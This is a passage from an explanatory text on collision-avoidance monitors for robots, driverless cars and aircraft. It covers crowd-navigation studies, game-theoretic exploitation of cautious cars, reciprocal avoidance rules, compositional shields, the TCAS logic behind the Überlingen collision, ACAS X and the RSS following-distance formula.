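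With several people and many possible paths, the planner can't list every combination the way the table does. It draws sample paths from each separate forecast, combines them into joint samples and weights each joint sample by *ψ*. About ten times a second, the robot takes one step, measures again and repeats the calculation. To keep up this pace in a large crowd, it considers only the five people it is most likely to hit.

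An extended version accounts for people having different destinations. Trautman recorded where people lingered in a university cafeteria, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain, and how they moved between them. The forecast for each person was then a mixture of paths to several destinations, weighted by how well each explained the person's movements so far.

### The cafeteria study

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported testing these planners among lunchtime crowds in that cafeteria, at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 m of open floor between the food counters, with between five and thirty people in the area. Signs at the doors warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. People in a crowd could hardly see an early version of the robot, a camera on a pole with a laptop on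 top, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

The team recorded 488 runs over about three months, using five ways of controlling the robot. The noncooperative planner used the same detailed forecasts of people's destinations as the extended planner, but had no interaction term. A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed. Six people also took turns driving the robot by remote control.

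| Control | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative planner | 89 | 28% |
| Extended cooperative planner | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None |
| Human driver | 85 | None |

Unsafe runs ended in an emergency stop rather than a collision. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. The operator was in effect the robot's monitor, and stopping was the fallback. The 488 runs include the stopped ones. Trautman, who designed the planners, was the operator for every run and so also judged when they had failed. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd, although they tried to keep it the same for every planner.

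The headline figures also exaggerate the benefit of expecting cooperation, because the planners did not face the same crowds. Trautman's thesis, which breaks down the runs by crowd density, shows that about 46 percent of the noncooperative planner's runs fell in the four densest bands with any unsafe runs, compared with 19 percent of the extended planner's. If the extended planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds and failed at its own rate in each band, about 32 percent of its runs would have been unsafe. The same adjustment gives about 42 percent for the basic planner. The cooperative planners still do much better, but the extended planner's advantage shrinks from a factor of more than three to about two.

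The room's walls account for part of the remaining difference. The noncooperative planner often found no way through the crowd and sent the robot along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. In an open square, the same detours might only have delayed the robot.

No planner coped with the densest crowds. In the two densest bands, the operator had to stop the extended planner in all five of its runs, while the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. The paper's summary still describes this planner as comparable with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre, which is close to shoulder to shoulder. When the planner finished a crossing, its time was similar to theirs.

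The study also does not measure how much a worst-case assumption would hinder the robot. The noncooperative planner assumed that people would ignore the robot and follow their most probable paths, so it did not allow for less likely movements, let alone for anyone trying to block it. It was unsafe because it was wrong about how people respond, and a worst-case monitor would have rejected many of its moves.

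The reactive planner is closer to a cautious monitor. Several times a second, it predicted the crowd half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop. It discarded every speed for which its approximate estimate of the chance of collision was above 30 percent, and chose the fastest of the rest. If none was left, the robot stopped. The designers tuned it to be as fast as possible while always remaining safe, and it needed no emergency stops. However, when the density was above 0.55 people per square metre, it made no progress until enough people had left. This delay may be acceptable if the robot can wait for the lunch rush to end, but it may be too long for a robot carrying medicine through a hospital.

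### When people do not make room

Expecting cooperation works only if people cooperate. Simulations are a poor test of whether they will, because the programmer decides how accommodating the simulated people are. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that a version of interacting Gaussian processes, Trautman's own earlier method, caused no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 percent of runs on the ETH recordings. A planner trained by reinforcement learning had no collisions in its developers' simulations and was also unsafe in 17 percent of runs on the recordings. Trautman and Patel attribute these differences to simulated people who give way too easily. Recordings err in the other direction, since a filmed pedestrian cannot react to the robot at all.

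A planner can also expect different amounts of cooperation from different people. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes each person by a distribution over paths, whose spread indicates how far that person would move to make room. In its example, a family walking together has a narrow distribution, so the robot expects to do more of the avoiding and goes around the family instead of splitting it up. During the encounter, the planner narrows the distribution of anyone who has already moved well out of the way, because that person has less room left to give.

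The best direct test of people's cooperation is a laboratory study at the University of Michigan and at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, analysed the behaviour of 80 people, who worked in pairs in a square area with sides of 3.5 m. Each pair fetched coloured blocks from piles on opposite sides and built towers, while a robot drove between the same small tables. The robot used the same controller throughout but five different ways of predicting people:

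- It took no account of them.
- It assumed they would stay where they were.
- It assumed they would continue at their present speed and direction.
- It used a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians.
- It used CoHAN, a planner that works out the robot's and the people's paths together and assumes that both sides share the avoiding equally.

Stratton and colleagues expected the neural network and CoHAN to do best, because both allow for cooperation. Neither gave a clear improvement. They measured teamwork by the number of tables that the people and the robot reached per second. CoHAN scored higher on this measure than the method that assumed people stand still, but both cooperative methods scored lower than the robot that took no account of people.

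To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each side did to avoid future collisions. A positive score means an agent moved to prevent a collision, and a negative score means it moved towards a more direct one.

| Site and robot | Robot's avoidance of people | People's avoidance of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 24.5 kg Stretch | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse, 227 kg PR2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

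At both sites the robot did significantly more of the avoiding. In Michigan, people on average moved slightly towards a collision with it. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near a table and kept blocking them. People may have deferred more to the bigger robot, but the sites also differed in culture and participants' ages, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

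These results count against CoHAN's assumption of equal sharing more than against cooperation in general. The robot that ignored everyone succeeded, which suggests that people do get out of the way when a slow robot leaves them no choice. Some participants found it more predictable, but people felt more discomfort around it than around the robot with the neural network. In Toulouse, people also felt more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly. The study measured output and comfort at speeds up to 0.3 m/s, so it does not show how many collisions would happen at higher speeds if a robot wrongly expected people to cooperate.

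### Avoiding the freeze without help

A planner can also try to avoid situations in which it would need help. The planner in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze, without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate.

1. A depth camera tracks the people in front of the robot and estimates their speed and direction.
2. The planner picks out those whose movement will bring them closer to the robot, such as a person crossing its path or walking straight at it.
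3. It predicts where each of them will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. This shape is the potential freezing zone. For one person, it is a circle.
4. If the robot is about to enter the zone and come uncomfortably close to someone, the planner turns it away by a small angle or steers it behind the nearest person.

Passing behind people leaves their way clear, so they don't need to react. The planner also turns early, while the robot still has space. In a simulated test, a pedestrian walked towards the robot from 3 m away and stopped directly in front of it. The robot froze, meaning that it got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds, in every trial with each of three earlier methods and in none with Frozone. When the pedestrian started from 4 m away, the robot froze in 81 to 100 percent of trials with the earlier methods and again in none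 with Frozone.

These freezing rates come from encounters with one person. In simulated crowds, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60 to 80 percent of attempts. It beat the other methods in a corridor and at a crossing. Among people moving at random, it tied with one method in one test and did slightly worse than another in a second test. When the camera's view contains more than one person per square metre, Frozone hands control to a separate planner trained by reinforcement learning. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation. They also observed that real people generally helped to avoid collisions, which made the real-world tests easier than the simulated ones. Their results therefore fit Trautman's claim about dense crowds, though in sparser crowds a robot that looks ahead can do a good deal without people's help.

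Recent trials have not settled how much cooperation a robot needs. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports that a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday, often navigating around ten people. The researchers saw no collisions or freezing. But the robot moved only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, and visitors may have made room for the supervisor as much as for the robot.

*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a test in an outdoor gym, where people were less helpful. They frequently blocked the robot's way, and it turned aside to let them pass. This demonstration shows that a robot can keep going in such a place, but not how often it would fail.

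Freezing also remains a problem. *CoopUQ* (2026) tested two small robots whose planner forecasts cooperative movement and its uncertainty, in four everyday settings with different numbers of pedestrians. When a robot ran out of time, it was mainly because it had been too cautious, slowing down or going back and forth among the furniture as people kept walking close to it. When pedestrians surrounded a robot and blocked the free space, it sometimes hit a wall, much as the noncooperative planner did in the cafeteria.

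Removing cooperation is a cleaner way to test how much a planner depends on it. In the simulator used for *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 people avoid one another but do not notice the robot, so a pushy robot cannot rely on them to move aside. However, they share 144 square metres, and the resulting density of about 0.14 people per square metre is a quarter of the density that stopped the reactive planner in the cafeteria. Comparisons at higher densities are difficult because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes, many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities.

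### People who exploit caution

So far, the uncontrolled agents have behaved much the same whatever the robot's policy, but people can also learn the policy and exploit it. During one cafeteria run, a diner approached to inspect the robot while its software was starting. The robot predicted a collision, stopped moving forward and turned on the spot to look for a clear path. The diner realised what it was doing and kept moving to stay directly in front of it, which Trautman and colleagues called the "robot dance". The diner was only playing, but anyone who wanted to hold up the robot could have done the same.

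*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse a higher-stakes version, in which a pedestrian wants to cross the road in front of a car. In this game of chicken, each side would like to go first, but both lose badly if neither gives way. The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Millard-Ball's own. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the driver's.

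| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −100, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

With a human driver, the game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Which one occurs depends on what the pedestrian and driver expect each other to do. If *p* is the probability that the car will not stop, crossing is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* to the pedestrian, compared with 0 for waiting. The pedestrian should therefore cross only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Even a slight chance that the driver is drunk, distracted or in a hurry is enough reason to wait.

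A car that is known to yield removes that chance. With *p* at zero, the pedestrian gains 1 by crossing and risks nothing, so always crosses, and the car always waits. Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that the pedestrian knows the car is sober, attentive and law-abiding. The car's safety record makes it easy to exploit. People who don't know at first how the cars behave can find out by dealing with them, as The Register (2016) notes in its account of the argument.

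Millard-Ball suggests that this could benefit a city by encouraging neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, since people could cross wherever they liked. But the cars' passengers and operators would be worse off. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050, and argues elsewhere that slow urban journeys could discourage people from adopting driverless cars.

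The argument depends on pedestrians recognising a driverless car, a condition that Millard-Ball also sets out, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*. While driverless and human-driven cars look alike on the road, pedestrians have to allow for a human driver. Suppose that human drivers fail to yield 5 percent of the time and driverless cars always yield. With the payoffs above, a pedestrian would gain by stepping out in front of an unidentified car only if more than about 80 percent of cars were driverless. If pedestrians could identify the driverless cars, they would gain by stepping out in front of them however few there were.

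So data on how people behave around human drivers may not predict how they will behave around the monitored car. A forecast that was accurate when the car first went into service could become wrong as people get used to the car. A worst-case monitor would stay safe under such a change because it already allows for people stepping out, but it would also give them the greatest incentive to step out.

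Millard-Ball had not tested the theory, but the experience of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides some indirect evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Waymo product director Chris Ludwick as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, where overly passive vehicles become disruptive. The newspaper compared the cars to a rule-follower who has tired of people taking advantage. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) adds that passengers noticed the cars hesitating less, passing closer to obstacles and overtaking faster, and relays reports of illegal U-turns and of cars rolling through stop signs.

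This supports the idea that excessive caution causes problems on real roads. It is weaker evidence that people were exploiting the cars, because a passive car can obstruct traffic even when nobody takes advantage of it. Ludwick gave the company's reasons, and none of these reports includes a count of how often pedestrians or drivers forced a Waymo to give way.

Some kinds of assertiveness don't require other people to cooperate. A pedestrian named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that when he crossed in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. The car saved some time without needing him to do anything more, but the move surprised him and would have been dangerous if he had turned back. Forcing a way into a gap, by contrast, works only if someone else brakes.

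The available safety figures cannot show whether the change made the cars more dangerous. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles, but also notes that US regulators have opened investigations into crashes and traffic violations. Waymo estimates that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people over more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but that total combines the years of more hesitant driving with the months after the change.

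## Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

In the Michigan and Toulouse study, the CoHAN planner relied on people to do half of the avoiding, but they did not. Machines are easier to hold to a fixed share, because a designer can program it into them or a regulator can require it. Each monitor can then rely on the other side to do its share. This still assumes cooperation, but the assumption is exact enough for an engineer to calculate what protection remains if the other side does nothing.

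### Half of the swerve each

In 2008, Jur van den Berg and colleagues proposed a rule for sharing the duty to avoid a collision, called reciprocal velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a robot hit another that keeps its present course and speed. Earlier planners chose a velocity outside this set, which works if only one of the robots does it.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other, each at 1 m/s, with their centres 10 m apart. Their centres must stay at least 1 m apart. They will meet in five seconds, so a robot acting alone has to move sideways at 0.2 m/s to clear the other by 1 m. If both do this, they are on course to pass 2 m apart. At the next update, however, each robot measures the other's new velocity and finds that the other's swerve is enough by itself. Both turn back to their direct paths and are on a collision course again.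 They can keep weaving like this until they meet.

Under the reciprocal rule, each robot takes the average of its present velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot moves sideways at 0.1 m/s and so shifts by half a metre. Neither then turns back, because the rule assumes the other robot will shift by only half a metre.

A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, turns this into a condition that a robot can check for many neighbours at once. Let *u* be the smallest change in the two robots' relative velocity that prevents a collision within a chosen time, and let *n* be the direction of that change. Robot A, now moving at *v*A, may choose any velocity *v* for which

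$$\Big(v-\big(v_A+\tfrac{1}{2}u\big)\Big)\cdot n\ \ge\ 0$$

Robot B uses the same condition with the signs of *u* and *n* reversed. Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least the full *u* in the direction *n*, which is enough to avoid the collision. A robot with several neighbours has one condition for each. It picks the velocity closest to the one it would otherwise use, among those that meet all the conditions. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity. The robot then picks the one that breaks the conditions least, and avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed.

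Now suppose robot B has no such software and drives straight on. Robot A's first correction puts the robots on course to pass only 0.5 m apart, and they would collide because they are 0.8 m wide. At the next update, robot A makes half of the remaining correction, which raises the distance to 0.75 m, still too little to avoid a collision. A third correction raises it to about 0.88 m, and each further one halves the shortfall again.

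The proof no longer applies, but robot A may still avoid a collision if it has time to make enough corrections. At ten updates a second, it can make about 50 corrections in five seconds, which is plenty in open space. If it meets robot B at a blind corner, it may have time for only a few, and each must be sharper because less time remains.

A designer could make robot A do the whole swerve by replacing the ½ in the condition with 1. That works if the neighbour never reacts, but it brings back the weaving if the neighbour runs the same program. To choose the right share, the designer therefore has to know what kind of agent the neighbour is. The neighbour can also undo the robot's correction by steering to the same side. If a cyclist does this at the same sideways speed as the robot, the correction adds no distance between them.

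### Promises that depend on other promises

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) divides the duty unequally. Each agent gets its own shield, built on stated guarantees about what other agents will do. Using separate shields avoids the heavy computation that a joint shield needs. The agents don't need to communicate once they are running.

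The main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Every second, each car brakes, accelerates or keeps its speed, and it must stay more than 0 m and less than 200 m behind the car ahead. Each car can measure its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

The designer cannot give every car a shield that controls the gap in front of it, because such a shield exists only for the last car. Car 5, for example, cannot stop car 4 from hitting it from behind, and in this model a crash brings both cars to a standstill. Car 5 then has no control over its distance to car 6, so its shield cannot guarantee that gap.

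Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting car 5's shield assume that car 4 will not hit it. Car 4's shield makes that promise, relying in turn on car 3, and so on back to car 1, which has nobody behind it and relies on no one. Using a notation in which ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G if A is true, the chain for three cars is

$$\langle \text{true}\rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1\rangle,\quad \langle G_1\rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2\rangle,\quad \langle G_1, G_2\rangle\, C_3\, \langle G_3\rangle$$

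The first guarantee holds without any assumption, which establishes the second, and the two together establish the third.

This reasoning fails if the promises are circular. Suppose two robots approach each other, and each robot's shield relies on the other's to prevent the collision. Each robot can then be "proved" safe whatever it does, so neither brakes. The reciprocal rule for velocities avoids this problem even though both robots rely on each other, because each robot makes its half of the change whether or not the other does.

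Brorholt and colleagues first measured how much computation the chain saves. They tried to build one joint shield for three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of the work done. When they cut the permitted gap from 200 m to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m gap, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and copied it to all nine controlled cars.

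They then trained the cars to follow closely. Shielded cars that learned one after another had an average gap of roughly 29 m, compared with about 80 m for shielded cars that chose at random, and the researchers saw no safety violations. A standard learning method without shields produced one policy with even smaller gaps, but its cars drove so close that they risked a crash. The unshielded cars still had many unsafe runs at the end of training.

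In a second test, ten chemical tanks supplied one another and two outside consumers. A tank's controller could open or close its three inlets but could not stop liquid from flowing out. For one of the last tanks, controlling the inlets was not enough to guarantee that the tank stayed filled, because its outside supplier might deliver less than the consumer drew. It was enough once the tanks upstream were guaranteed not to run dry. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

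Every agent that made a promise in these experiments had a shield to enforce it, so the experiments do not show what happens when one of them has no shield. The structure of the proof gives a partial answer. Suppose a stranger drives car 5 with no shield. Cars 1 to 4 keep their guarantee, because it relies only on the cars behind them and already allows for anything the car in front may do. Cars 6 to 9 lose theirs, because their shields prevent them from driving into the car ahead only until a crash from behind disables them. A designer who controls only one agent should therefore look for a guarantee that depends on as few other agents as possible, which makes the back of the line the safest place for that agent's car.

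### How TCAS divides the work

Aircraft divide the work during the encounter itself. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last layer of protection, after flight route design and air traffic control. Two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, led the United States to require such a system on large aircraft (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). TCAS has less authority than the monitors described so far, because it gives pilots instructions but can't fly the aircraft.

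TCAS reaches its advice in four steps:

1. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft. Their transponders, which are automatic radios, reply with their altitude, and TCAS estimates their distance and direction from the replies.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon come too close, it first alerts the pilots to the traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb".
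3. To choose between up and down, it calculates the result of a standard climb and a standard descent. It assumes that the pilots respond after five seconds, and it picks the direction that gives more vertical separation.
4. It selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

If both aircraft have TCAS, each unit also sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the designers considered this necessary because the two units' measurements can differ, so both might otherwise order a climb. If the units choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to change.

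An aircraft with a transponder but no TCAS receives no advisory, so the equipped aircraft has to do all the avoiding. Gliders and other small aircraft may not have a transponder either, in which case TCAS can't detect them.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both had TCAS II version 7, then the newest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what followed, partly from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

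A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

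| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins instruction to descend | Level |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb. Crew starts to descend | TCAS: descend. Crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats instruction | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: increase descent |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
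| 21:35:24 | TCAS: increase climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, although it was to the left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

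The two TCAS units had coordinated to advise opposite manoeuvres, as designed. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories. The Tupolev's crew went against its advisory without considering the one the other crew had probably received.

The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction, and that put them in the Tupolev's path. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below them when the paths crossed. If the other side doesn't do its part, a manoeuvre that would otherwise be safe can therefore be more dangerous than no manoeuvre.

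The BFU did not blame only the controller and the Tupolev's crew. Under the international rules, pilots were supposed to use TCAS but were also free to use their own judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described TCAS as an additional instrument and called the controller's instructions and visual observation the most important means of avoiding collisions. In October 2002, the investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. They later recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically. The Boeing's crew had taken 23 seconds to report theirs by radio, and the controller missed the report.

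### Changing the advice when the other crew does not comply

Version 7 could reverse its advice during an encounter, and at Überlingen a reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. To prevent frequent reversals, however, the system would reverse its advice only if the aircraft it would now tell to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed too close in altitude to meet this condition, so the advice was not reversed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributory factor in the Überlingen accident and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan.

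Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, describe another weakness. Each unit predicted its own aircraft's path as if the pilots were following the advice, so the Tupolev's unit kept predicting a climb while the aircraft descended.

A modification called CP112E corrected both problems. The unit now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advice. If the pilots are not complying, it uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed in its predictions. CP112E also relaxes the separation condition, so that two aircraft descending together can receive opposite advice. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to test CP112E, dates the proposal to 2004. FlightGlobal reports that it became part of TCAS version 7.1. Engineers had developed an earlier form, CP112, before the collision. When Eurocontrol replayed the accident with CP112, the Boeing received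 a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if its crew had followed it.

Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations of more than a million encounters per run, based on models of real traffic. They counted near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table gives the remaining risk as a percentage of the risk without TCAS. One traffic model represents European airspace, and the other is a standard model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

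| Other aircraft | European model, version 7 | European model, CP112E | ICAO model, version 7 | ICAO model, CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS and follows it | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Has TCAS and ignores it | 23.1% | 20.2% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| Has no TCAS | 23.1% | 22.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% |

TCAS still prevents most near collisions when only one crew follows it. But under version 7, the remaining risk was about 12 times higher in the European model, and 42 times higher in the ICAO model, than when both crews complied. The ICAO model also suggests that an aircraft that agrees to a manoeuvre but doesn't perform it can be more dangerous than one that never agreed to one. CP112E reduces the risk when only one crew complies, but it remains far higher than when both do.

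The improvement was larger in simulations of encounters like the one at Überlingen, where CP112E prevented 46 percent of the near collisions that occurred under version 7. At the lowest altitudes it prevented only about 24 percent, because TCAS gives its advice just 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft are closest. That leaves it little time to detect that a crew is not complying and reverse its advice.

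If every crew complied, the CP112E change would cause slightly more near collisions than it prevented, although both numbers would be tiny. It becomes worthwhile once compliance falls below about 99 percent. Real compliance was far lower. In radar recordings from around Boston, most pilots did not respond both promptly and correctly, and a fairly large share moved in the direction opposite to the one instructed.

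Zeitlin and colleagues estimated from two incidents at one airline that the flaw in version 7 would cause one mid-air collision in Europe about every four years. Two incidents are very little evidence, and the team's range for how often such incidents happen corresponds to anything from about one collision a year to one in thirty years. Changing the logic was still reasonable because the Überlingen collision had already shown that the flaw could kill people.

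### ACAS X

The rules of TCAS are hard to improve one at a time because a change to one can affect many kinds of encounter. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table that a computer has optimised in advance. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how engineers produce it. They first build a probabilistic model of how both aircraft may move, including how long the pilots may take to respond. They then assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. The computer finds the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation *s*:

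$$J(s)=\min_{a}\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]$$

Here *a* is an advisory or no advisory, *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that it leads to situation *s′* one step later. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Like a probabilistic shield, it weights each possible move by its probability.

For example, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an advisory. If the chance of a near collision is 0.3 percent without an advisory and 0.05 percent with one, the expected penalty is 30 for waiting and 15 (5 + 10) for issuing the advisory, so the system issues it. If the chances are 0.1 percent and 0.02 percent, the expected penalty is 10 for waiting and 12 (2 + 10) for issuing the advisory, so the system waits.

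The full model has up to 10 million situations. In 2012, a desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes, and the table took up about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second and looks up the best action in the table, allowing for uncertainty in its measurements.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the optimised system may briefly delay its advice until it is clearer which will end up higher. At Überlingen, TCAS chose which aircraft should climb based on an altitude difference of about 50 feet. Waiting makes the first advice less likely to be wrong, but it would not make a crew follow it.

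ACAS X is also designed to allow for pilots who don't respond, and *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, a summary of the programme, lists this among the uncertainties in the system's model. The version for large airliners still uses the same messages as TCAS to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, partly because the two systems will operate in the same airspace for years.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS on simulated encounters and on recordings of more than 100,000 real ones in which TCAS had issued an alert. ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts and reduced the risk of collision by 47 percent, from 9.0 to 4.8 percent of the risk aircraft would face without either system. These are the developers' own results from before the first planned flight test, and the engineers had repeatedly tuned the system on the same four groups of test data. The results are therefore better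 evidence that the method works than of exactly how much it would help in service.

The reduction in alerts matters because most TCAS advisories interrupt normal, safe flights. About half of those recorded in the United States came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility. ACAS X issued 56 percent fewer alerts in such encounters, and 78 percent fewer when the planned separation was 1,000 feet. Pilots who receive fewer false alarms may trust the real ones more, which would help with the main weakness of TCAS.

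Katz and colleagues put the present rate at about one mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Better radar, air traffic control and training contributed to that improvement, so the safety record does not show how much of it is due to TCAS or ACAS X. By October 2025, ACAS X had become an accepted international standard, but regulators still required TCAS.

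In the 2012 tests, ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, issuing 38 percent more advisories. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together on purpose, but the model used for the optimisation did not include such approaches. The system therefore treated a neighbour on a normal landing as more of a threat than it was. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought a solution might require more information from the neighbouring aircraft.

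## Assuming only reasonably foreseeable behaviour

Two aircraft with TCAS can agree by radio on which of them climbs, but a self-driving car usually has no such agreement with the driver of the van ahead. Its monitor can instead decide how close is too close by assuming bounds on the van's behaviour, such as a limit on how hard it will brake.

The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model in the Mobileye paper that described the boxed-in car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that a computer could verify, partly because they estimated that proving a car safe by mileage alone would take 30 billion miles. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. In practice, human drivers make reasonable assumptions about one another, and RSS quantifies them.

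### Five rules

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Rules 1 and 2 give each car a safe distance lengthwise and sideways. Under rule 3, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to stop.

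For Rule 4, RSS lets a car assume a top speed for vehicles it cannot see. This speed depends on the road and on who has priority. Without such a limit, a car could never pull out past a building that blocks its view, because a fast enough vehicle might always be on its way.

### The safe following distance

The minimum gap between a rear car and the car in front is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

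- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a*max,accel is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- *a*min,brake is the least braking that the rear car must then achieve.
- *a*max,brake is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

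Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking takes another 21²/8, or about 55.1 m, so the car needs 65.4 m to stop.

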